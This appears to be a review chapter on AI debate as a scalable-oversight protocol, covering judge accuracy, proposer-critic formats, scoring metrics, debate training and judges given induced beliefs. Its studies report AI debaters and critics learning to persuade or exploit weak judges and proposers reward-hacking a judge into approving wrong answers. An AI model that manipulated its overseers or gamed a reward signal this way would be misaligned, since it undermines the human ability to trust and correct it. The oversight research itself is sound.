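Debate lowers $r$ and raises $w$. It improves overall accuracy only if the gain in $w$ is more than $q/(1-q)$ times the loss in $r$. When 84% of choices are correct ($q = 0.84$), the gain must be more than 5.25 times the loss, and when 71% are correct, more than about 2.4 times. This helps explain why debate was not more accurate overall. On hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate in open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, and the weaker judges were less accurate in open debate.

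Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage in debate, because a judge that approves right and wrong answers alike would reinforce a model's mistakes in training.

Kenton and colleagues reused the transcripts from assigned debate for open debate. They labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's answer under direct judgement as the side that had "chosen". The judge's overall accuracy should therefore be the same in open and assigned debate. The relabelling shows which errors the judge catches, but not how a debater would behave if it were told that it could choose.

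### Persuasive debaters and mathematics problems

When judges could not read the story, more persuasive debaters had made them more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested for the same effect on all their tasks with five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 with best-of-4 sampling. Each debater wrote a single opening argument, and Pro 1.5 judged.

When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters again led to more accurate verdicts. When there was no hidden text, the debaters' ratings were closer together and accuracy changed little. Every debater did better when defending the correct answer, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's rating. Accuracy depends on the size of that advantage, so there was little reason for accuracy to rise. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge depends less on the debaters when it can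 work on the question directly.

In a 2024 Alignment Forum post, Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa reported a similar test on GSM8K alone. They generated 100 wrong answers with worked solutions, so each question had a right and a wrong option. They compared direct judgement, consultancy and single-turn debate, using seven debaters and four judges, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat direct judgement. A debater's persuasiveness did not predict the judge's accuracy.

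The judges' preferences for particular debaters may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater most often, and Llama 2 7B most often chose the larger Llama 2 13B. If a debater wins because the judge prefers its style, a high rating doesn't show that its arguments are sound. The test also had only one turn, so debaters couldn't point out errors in each other's solutions.

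The same researchers later got a better result in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). They again used 100 GSM8K questions, but GPT-4o mini was the judge, and some of the debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. They compared protocols by the agent score difference, which is the extra reward a model earns for defending the true answer. Debate beat direct judgement on this measure, and debaters that scored higher also gave the true answer a larger advantage. Consultancy did worse than direct judgement, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to manipulate it.

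In simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the agent score difference effectively measures the judge's own score, so the choice of measure alone can't explain the improvement. The calculator might explain it, although the judge and debaters had also changed. A debater can report a reliable calculation and the judge can use it, much like a quotation. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

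Training debaters on mathematics makes the gap between persuasion and accuracy more dangerous. In their 2026 study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers add measures to restrain them.

### Whether judging a debate is an unfamiliar task

Kenton and colleagues suspect that models lack practice at weighing disputes because of how developers fine-tune them. Users mostly ask questions and expect answers, so the training data probably contains many direct questions and few disputes to settle. Developers also choose between training methods by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks consist of direct questions. If lack of practice is the problem, some training in judging debates should make a model more accurate with a debate than with direct judgement.

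Their own data gave this idea little support. Showing the judge six worked examples in its prompt did not significantly improve accuracy, though six examples are a poor substitute for training. Asking the judge to reason before answering either made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspect that a weak judge that reasons for itself pays less attention to the better reasoning in the transcript.

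Other researchers had trained judges, but in debates where the judge couldn't see the text the debaters were arguing about. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy to the level of Claude 2.1, and Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts. Neither study shows whether training helps a judge that has the same information as the debaters.

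*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports a direct test using questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong answer to set against the right one. The experimenters fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, labelled with the correct answers, and compared each one with a blind judge, as in Radhakrishnan's experiment. The baseline is fair because both judges have had the same practice with the subject matter.

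| Accuracy on 1,000 test questions | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debate | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| Debate with best-of-4 arguments | 75.2% | 79.75% |

The gains range from about 4 to nearly 7 points. The larger ones are clearly real, since chance would typically shift a difference between two such scores by about 2 points. The experimenters found no gain from debate without fine-tuning on questions of this kind, as Kenton and colleagues would have predicted. A trained GPT-4o judge scored 79.8% without reading debates, and the smaller GPT-4o mini matched that score when it read them.

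When each judge heard debates between copies of its own model, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by half a point, GPT-4o mini's by 4.65 points, and GPT-4o's by 3.05 points, though the GPT-4o gain was not statistically significant. Training the judge seems to help most when the debaters know more than it does.

But the trained judges may have learned to spot half-hearted arguments rather than to weigh arguments. Models trained with RLHF may argue less forcefully for answers they rate as false, and 500 examples could be enough to teach a judge to recognize this in GPT-4o's arguments. That cue would disappear if developers trained debaters to win from either side. When the experimenters trained judges on debates by models of varying skill, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the gain from training disappeared. They guess that the judge had learned to ignore the debates.

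So one direct test supports the suggestion, using one dataset and models from a single developer. Lack of practice probably explains part of debate's poor record. To find out how much of the improvement is real skill at judging, someone would have to test the trained judges on unfamiliar debaters that argue equally hard for both sides.

### A small test with conflicting rules

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a four-week course project by one person, used BoardgameQA, a set of puzzles about imaginary board games in which rules conflict and some take priority over others. One rule might imply that a liger suspects a goat, while a higher-priority rule implies the opposite but applies only under certain conditions. The solver must decide whether a statement is proved, disproved or unknown.

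The project used 120 puzzles, with 40 for each answer. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet debated each puzzle twice with their positions swapped, which gave 240 verdicts per judge (81 for DeepSeek V3, because of slow servers). Some accuracy changes were large:

| Judge | Direct judgement | After debate | Direct, adjusted for guessing | Debate, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.8% | 67.5% | 19% | 35% |
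| DeepSeek V3 | 64.2% | 79.0% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 65.8% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 61.3% | 54% | 23% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.8% | 50.8% | 41% | 2% |

The first two columns of percentages are not comparable, because direct judgement offered three answers and each debate put forward only two. Guessing would score 33% in the first case and 50% in the second. The last two columns adjust for this by assuming that a judge either knows the answer or guesses evenly among $n$ options, which gives

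$$\text{share known}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/n}{1-1/n}.$$

On this rough estimate, Haiku and DeepSeek V3 still improve, but GPT-4o's apparent gain becomes a loss, and Gemini 1.5 Flash does little better than chance.

The way the project paired the options creates another problem. When the correct answer was "proved", the opponent always argued for "disproved". When it was "disproved", the opponent always argued for "unknown", and when it was "unknown", the opponent always argued for "proved". A judge that ignored the arguments and preferred "proved" to "disproved" and "disproved" to "unknown" would get the first two kinds of puzzle right and the third wrong, scoring 67%. A judge with the reverse preferences would score 33%. A preference for certain answers could therefore be enough to produce changes as large as those in the table. The changes were uneven across answers. In debates between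 copies of Haiku, Haiku's accuracy as judge rose by 47.5 points on puzzles where the answer was "disproved".

The judges may also have had less to read after a debate than before it. In one case, Sonnet doubted a step because neither debater had quoted the relevant rule, which suggests that it was working from quotations and not from the full list of rules. If so, part of Sonnet's fall in accuracy came from missing information. The fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and the test may have overstated its significance by treating two debates about the same puzzle as independent.

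*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* also reports that judges scored 0% when neither debater defended the correct answer. This result follows from the format, because the judges could only answer A or B. It does illustrate a limit of assigned debate, which can produce a correct judgment only if the correct answer is among the options.

### Why a good judge has little to gain

A judge that answers well alone has few errors for a debate to correct and many right answers for it to spoil. Let $a$ be the judge's accuracy alone, $g$ the share of its wrong answers that the debate corrects and $h$ the share of its right answers that the debate overturns. Accuracy then changes by

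$$\Delta=(1-a)\,g-a\,h.$$

Suppose debates correct 30% of a judge's wrong answers and overturn 10% of its right ones. A judge with 50% initial accuracy gains 10 percentage points, one at 75% stays at 75%, and one at 90% loses 6 points. To avoid lowering accuracy at 90%, debates would have to correct wrong answers at nine times the rate at which they overturn right ones.

Both rates also depend on the judge. A stronger judge should be harder to mislead, which lowers $h$. But its remaining errors will mostly be on hard questions, which are likely to be hard for debaters of the same ability too, and this lowers $g$. An assigned debate includes a determined defence of the wrong answer even when every model involved would answer correctly on its own. On easy questions, this exposes the judge to an argument it would not otherwise have seen.

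This would explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after debates between copies of itself. The board-game results fit less well, even apart from their flaws. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both started at about 60%, yet one rose by 6 points and the other fell by 10, so starting accuracy can't be the only factor. The judge must also be able to tell sound objections from unsound ones, and the debaters must have knowledge that it lacks. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's claims.

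## Accuracy when a critic may agree with the proposed answer

In proposer-critic debate, neither side has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, because the critic may agree with the proposer. The format also works for tasks without answer options, such as writing a program.

### From an answer to a verdict and a reward

Elasky and colleagues ran their proposer-critic debates in four steps:

1. The proposer writes a solution to the problem.
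2. The critic reads the solution, reasons about whether it is correct, and commits to agreeing or disagreeing.
3. Both models write two rounds of speeches. They write simultaneously, and neither may switch position.
4. The judge, which can see the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

The baselines remove parts of this procedure. In open consultancy, there is no critic and the proposer defends its own solution. In *opening-only debate*, the judge sees only the solution and the critic's first statement. In *answer-only judging*, which Elasky and colleagues call opening-only consultancy, the judge sees the solution and no arguments. This is close to how an ordinary AI grader works in RLAIF, and it is easier than direct judgement, where the judge must solve the problem itself.

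A developer can use the verdict as a training reward. Kenton and colleagues (2026) asked the judge for eight independent verdicts on each exchange. The proposer's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received $1-r$. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

The judge can approve a wrong solution (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Elasky and colleagues consider false positives more harmful in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas false negatives only withhold a deserved reward.

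### The first experiments

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results. They paired GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B debaters with a Qwen3-4B judge. The tasks were BigCodeBench+ programming problems, graded by automated tests, and ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. Half of the 16 conditions used proposer-critic debate. In the other half, two proposers each wrote a solution, and the judge could approve both, one or neither.

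The judge was less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1. Six of the 11 losses came from debates with two proposers. If only statistically significant differences count, proposer-critic debate had five losses, two ties and the one win. That win came on ARC-AGI with the GPT-5 models, when the debaters wrote four versions of each speech and used the best. The judge was then right 80.1% of the time after debate and 75.0% after consultancy. Without this selection, it was right 72.6% of the time after debate and 78.0% after consultancy.

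The speeches added little to the judge's accuracy in any format. When Elasky and Nakasako removed them and showed the judge only the solutions, the judge was at least as accurate in nearly every condition.

The worst result came from debates between two GPT-5-mini proposers on programming problems. The judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after debate, 39% after consultancy and 30% without speeches. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was right 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two models confidently answered each other's objections, the judge concluded that one of them had to be right.

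Elasky and colleagues later blamed much of this on the benchmark. They audited the original BigCodeBench and found faults in 646 of its 1,140 problems. One problem asks for a series with one entry for each day in a range, including the first and last days. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten entries, but the test was written for nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test. Some of the judge's false positives may therefore have been correct verdicts.

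Faulty tests can't be the whole explanation. Debate also trailed consultancy on ARC-AGI before speeches were selected, and an ARC-AGI solution is correct only if it exactly matches the target grid.

### When the critic is better than the judge

For their next study, Elasky and colleagues chose mostly stronger models and tasks with more reliable answers. They used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In each of the five pairings, one model was both proposer and critic, and a model that solved fewer of the problems was the judge.

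The table gives the percentage of solutions that the critic and the judge misclassified. The critic's figure counts its decisions to agree or disagree.

| Debater and judge | Task | Critic | Judge, answer only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 9.1 | 24.2 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 21.9 | 37.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
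| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 10.7 | 21.7 | 19.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 20.3 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 23.7 | 25.1 | 23.6 | 22.4 |

In the first three pairings, the critic made far fewer errors than the judge did when given only the answer, and debate brought the judge's accuracy close to the critic's. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was about as good. Debate made no significant difference in either of these two pairings.

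Elasky and colleagues conclude from this that debate helps when the critic has a *usable advantage*, meaning that the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does from the answer alone, and the judge checks the critic's claims. It isn't enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking, but two of the pairings showed no gain.

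Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. They fell from 18.3% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8.3% under debate in the Gemini pairing, from 27.7% to 18.5% in the Opus pairing, and from 16.0% to 8.7% in the larger Qwen pairing. False negatives changed by less than three percentage points. The proposer's defence of its own solution had made the judge too ready to approve it, and the critic gave the judge a specific reason to reject it.

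Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The critic's advantage was also largest on the puzzles, where the judges were weakest, so the data can't fully separate the effect of this condition from the effects of other differences in ability.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also tested the two Qwen pairings and the gpt-oss pairing on competition mathematics. Debate beat consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. It did not help the smaller Qwen pairing on either task, and it helped the gpt-oss pairing on mathematics but not on code. The critic's advantage on one task may not carry over to another, so a developer would need to measure it on the task at hand.

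### Scoring a judge that tends to approve

Elasky and colleagues used *macro-F1* as their main measure, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge that approves too much. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting wrong ones. Each score has the form

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

When correct solutions are the positive class, $TP$ counts correct solutions the judge approves, $FP$ counts wrong solutions it approves, and $FN$ counts correct solutions it rejects. When wrong solutions are the positive class, $TP$ counts wrong solutions the judge rejects, $FP$ counts correct solutions it rejects, and $FN$ counts wrong solutions it approves.

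*Youden's J* is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves minus the share of wrong solutions that it approves:

$$J=P(\text{approve}\mid\text{correct})-P(\text{approve}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose approval doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, however often it approves. Balanced accuracy is $J$ rescaled to $(1+J)/2$.

Suppose three invented judges each assess 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct.

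| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 0.48 | 0 |
| Has some skill | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.76 | 0.5 |

The skilled judge's F1 is 126/145 = 0.87 for correct solutions and 36/55 = 0.65 for wrong ones, which averages to 0.76. Its J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

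Neither of the other two judges can tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but the coin-tosser gets a higher macro-F1 score. Julian Michael raised this problem in a comment on the study. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate could get a higher macro-F1 score merely because its verdicts are more evenly split. Earlier experimenters had avoided the problem by making half of the defended answers wrong, which let them use plain accuracy.

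Elasky and colleagues agreed that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge approves, and calculated how much this mattered for the larger Qwen pairing on code. The proposer was right 73.7% of the time. The judge approved 79.0% of solutions after debate and 86.4% after consultancy. Judges that approved at random at those rates would have macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the real judges' scores differed by 14 points. They also recalculated the results with J, and debate remained significantly better in all five comparisons in which it had helped.

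Their reply answers the objection for these experiments. J is also the better measure for future experiments. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing AI judges because accuracy and F1 both change with the proportion of correct answers.

Plain accuracy still matters to a developer whose model is usually right. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate raised balanced accuracy by 14.3 points but plain accuracy by only 7.6, because most solutions were correct and the judge already approved most of those. On mathematics, the same pairing gained 6.3 points of balanced accuracy and 2.5 of plain accuracy.

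### Removing the rebuttals

Opening-only debate keeps the critic's first statement and removes everything after it. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight comparisons and names each pairing by its debater.

| Debater | Task | Debate | Opening-only debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6 | Logic | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
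| Qwen3.5-122B | Mathematics | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Mathematics | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

The rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairings that gained on code and logic, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems. On code, rebuttals led the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, to change 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but its verdicts were no better overall. Elasky and colleagues estimate that in the Gemini pairing, a full debate cost $0.49 per puzzle and a debate with only opening statements cost $0.13.

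In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge was much more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but no more accurate than when it saw the answer alone. Debate's advantage there arose because consultancy lowered the judge's accuracy. Debate beat answer-only judging by more than two points in four of the eight comparisons: both logic pairings, and the larger Qwen pairing on both its tasks.

In the original debate proposal, the debaters narrow their dispute until the judge can settle it. These results suggest that one good objection is often enough for the tasks tested, perhaps because a single failing input proves that a program is wrong. Elasky and colleagues measured only the verdicts, so rebuttals might still help in training.

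The research group Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals affected accuracy when it used the judge's scores to select solutions, a substitute for training that takes less compute. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, and calculated how often the judge's top-scoring solution would be correct. Adding a critic generally raised this accuracy. Adding a rebuttal raised it further on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting more persuasive critiques added almost nothing to accuracy. The main experiment covered only 28 problems, so the differences between tasks may not hold on a larger set.

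### Checking a critique or trusting it

A judge can test a critic's claim, for example by tracing a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, or accept the claim because the critic made it. Both raise the judge's accuracy if the critic is usually right, but a judge that merely trusts the critic will repeat the critic's mistakes.

One programming problem asks for a tree with a given number of nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a requested sum. The proposer's program treated the number of nodes as the smallest allowed sum. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic objected that the smallest possible sum for $n$ nodes is $2n-1$. The judge then worked through a three-node case that neither debater had tried. The subtree sizes added up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, more than the requested sum, so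 the judge rejected the program for accepting an impossible request.

A gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected a correct objection. The critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was zero, where the answer should be 1. The judge wrote out a table of checks without tracing the actual code. In the table, the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1, but no such rule existed, and the program would have printed 4. The judge approved the solution with a stated confidence of 0.99.

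Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts with correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done its own checking. Judges in the three pairings that gained accuracy had done so in 78–100% of these cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge checked in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. No person verified Claude's labels, but the fall for gpt-oss is too large for small labelling errors to explain.

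In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues also compared the judge's recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Recall is the share of cases of a given kind that the judge identifies correctly. For the gpt-oss pairing, recall was 0.903 when the critic was right and 0.564 when the critic was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.875 and 0.466 for the larger Qwen pairing, and 0.775 and 0.522 for the smaller one.

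They take the falls as a sign that judges often approve what the critic says despite instructions to verify it. But they warn against comparing different pairings, because a better critic makes fewer mistakes and the problems it still gets wrong are likely to be harder. The same selection effect weakens the comparison within a single pairing, since a problem the critic gets wrong would probably be hard for the judge even without a critique.

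The larger Qwen pairing has the biggest fall in recall, yet its judge did its own checking in nearly all the correct verdicts that Claude Opus reviewed. Both can be true because the review rates come only from correct verdicts, and a judge may check a solution and still miss an error that the critic missed. The judge and critic also came from the same model family, so they may tend to miss the same errors. An experimenter could separate the judge's trust in the critic from the difficulty of the task by showing the judge a correct and an incorrect critique of the same solution.

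In another test, having a critic helped a larger judge less. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already playing the critic, and left the transcripts unchanged. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 after consultancy, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after debate, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3. With a simpler judge prompt, the lead was 7 points for the smaller judge and 2 points for the larger one, and the 2-point lead could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues consider 7 points the more reliable estimate for the smaller judge, because the first prompt had made it reject too many correct solutions when there was no critic.

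### Training the critic to win

Michael also objected that a critic free to agree is not an opponent. He compared the set-up to an AI grader with some extra scaffolding, and argued that research on scalable oversight needs to test debaters with opposing interests. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they wanted to train models on both kinds of debate. In their planned version, the models would receive opposite rewards when they disagreed. When they agreed, both would be penalized if they were wrong and would receive nothing otherwise. The penalty should discourage lazy agreement, but in real use it would depend on the judge noticing an error that both models had endorsed.

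Kenton and colleagues had already given their critic an opposing interest by rewarding it with $1-r$. They trained one model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both proposer and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. In the baseline, they trained the proposer on the same judge's verdicts without a critic. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

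The judge's score was its Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the baseline, this score fell steadily. The proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, so it was learning to convince the judge of wrong answers. With debate, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

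Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline and 74.7% with debate. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded the proposer for correct answers directly, it reached 77.3%, an approximate upper limit for training with a judge. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and this limit that debate covers:

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%.$$

The 45% corresponds to only about two percentage points. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

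Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. A baseline with equally slow learning would show how much of the delay was due to the critic.

The critic often agreed with the proposer early in training but rarely did by the end, even though one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Agreeing usually reduced its reward. Kenton and colleagues can tolerate this because a developer would use only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic. They need the critic to help produce a reward that pushes the proposer towards correct answers.

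That reward can also fail. In preliminary runs without limits on the critic, the critic learned to win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of finding real errors, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limiting the length of critiques prevented the collapse, but it may leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Carro and colleagues call debate training promising but say that judge exploitation is still an open problem.

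Preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Rebuttals helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This weaker judge stayed accurate longest when the proposer could answer the critique, and lost accuracy fastest when there was no critic.

Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic separately, with access to the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the frozen judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge too rarely abandoned its first assessment.

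## What debate does to a judge's earlier answer

A judge can gain from a debate only if it sometimes changes its mind, but if it does so too easily, it gives up right answers. Carro and colleagues measured both effects by questioning eight AI models and a group of people before and after debates.

### Judges without an induced belief

The hundred questions cover ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D bioprinting and nuclear fusion. Each topic has a true general statement and a false one. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement is that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, and the false one is that they haven't. Each question has two options, one following from each statement. For a question about US policy in the 1970s, the true option is that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it funded some research and then decided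 the idea wasn't viable.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each copy had to argue from the general statement that matched its option. In the debate about US policy, one side pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The AI judges read each debate in both argument orders, which produced just under 200 verdicts per judge. Each of the 92 human judges read one debate.

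The table shows results for the human judges and the five proprietary models. The counts are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
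| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| Human judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |

After correction for multiple tests, the gains are statistically significant for the human judges (p = 0.028) and GPT-5.2 (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's loss is not quite significant (p = 0.068). The two models' p-values are too close to justify treating GPT-5.2's gain as real and Claude's loss as noise. Without the correction, they are about 0.007 and 0.017. Both uncorrected values are probably too low, because a judge's two verdicts on the same question are unlikely to be independent.

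Three small open models did worse. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's loss is statistically significant. Much of Gemma's loss came from debates in which the argument for the correct option appeared second.

The answer key may also contain errors. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements, and no domain experts checked them. For instance, the general statement about bioprinting that is labeled true implies that human organs have already been printed, which an expert might dispute. A few doubtful items would matter little for a judge that starts near 50% accuracy, but they could account for many of the 14 "wrong" answers that Gemini 3 Flash gave before the debates.

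### Knowledge the judge already has

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in their AI judges' training data, so those judges started with few errors to correct. The human judges knew little about the topics and started with accuracy below 50%.

The counts in the table allow a rough test of this explanation. Human judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and lost 11% of their right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost 11% of its right answers, but it started with 162 of them. If a judge with the human judges' rates had started at Claude's accuracy of 85.3%, its accuracy would have fallen by almost 4 points. If a judge with GPT-4o's rates had started at the human judges' 41.3%, its accuracy would have risen by almost 15 points, close to the 16 points the human judges gained.

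Much of the contrast between people and the larger models could therefore come from differences in starting accuracy. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the rates depend on a few dozen wrong answers per judge and would probably change with the judge's starting accuracy.

Starting accuracy doesn't explain Gemma's result. With the human rates, a judge that started at 72.3% would have gained about 2 points, but Gemma lost 25 points. Starting accuracy also can't explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, since both started at about 85%.

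### Giving the judge a true or a false belief

To study judges that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues induced beliefs in them. The simplest method used a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before any other input. In it, they gave the judge one of the two general statements as its prior belief and told it to respond from that perspective throughout. A judge with the false belief about supersonic aircraft would tend to choose the false option about US policy. On average, 87% of the first answers matched the induced belief.

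With the open models, the researchers also tried *persona capping*, which changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They had each model answer 50 science questions in the role of a persona, such as a physicist for true beliefs or someone with a lifelong fear of flying for false ones. They compared the average activations with those of the model in its ordinary role, which gave a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one that represents the persona. While the model was judging, they adjusted its activations $\mathbf{h}$ at several layers:

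$$\mathbf{h}\leftarrow\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{v}\,\min\bigl(\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle-\tau,\;0\bigr).$$

$\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how far the activations already point in the persona's direction, and $\tau$ is the minimum allowed. If $\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds three units of $\mathbf{v}$. If $\langle\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}\rangle$ is above 5, nothing changes. A third method, persona prompting, added demographic details such as religion and gender to the system prompt.

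The next table shows accuracy before and after a debate for judges that received their belief through the system prompt. The human judges already held their beliefs.

| Judge | With a true belief | With a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
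| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Human judges | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |

Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever belief they already had, whether it was true or false. For Claude, the gain in accuracy from true beliefs and the loss from false ones nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. Neither of Claude's shifts was statistically significant in this experiment, but the same pattern appeared in others. In one variation, the judge read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 96.5% when the judge's belief was true and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% when it was false. Judges in the later panel experiments shifted in the same directions when they read the debates alone, before conferring.

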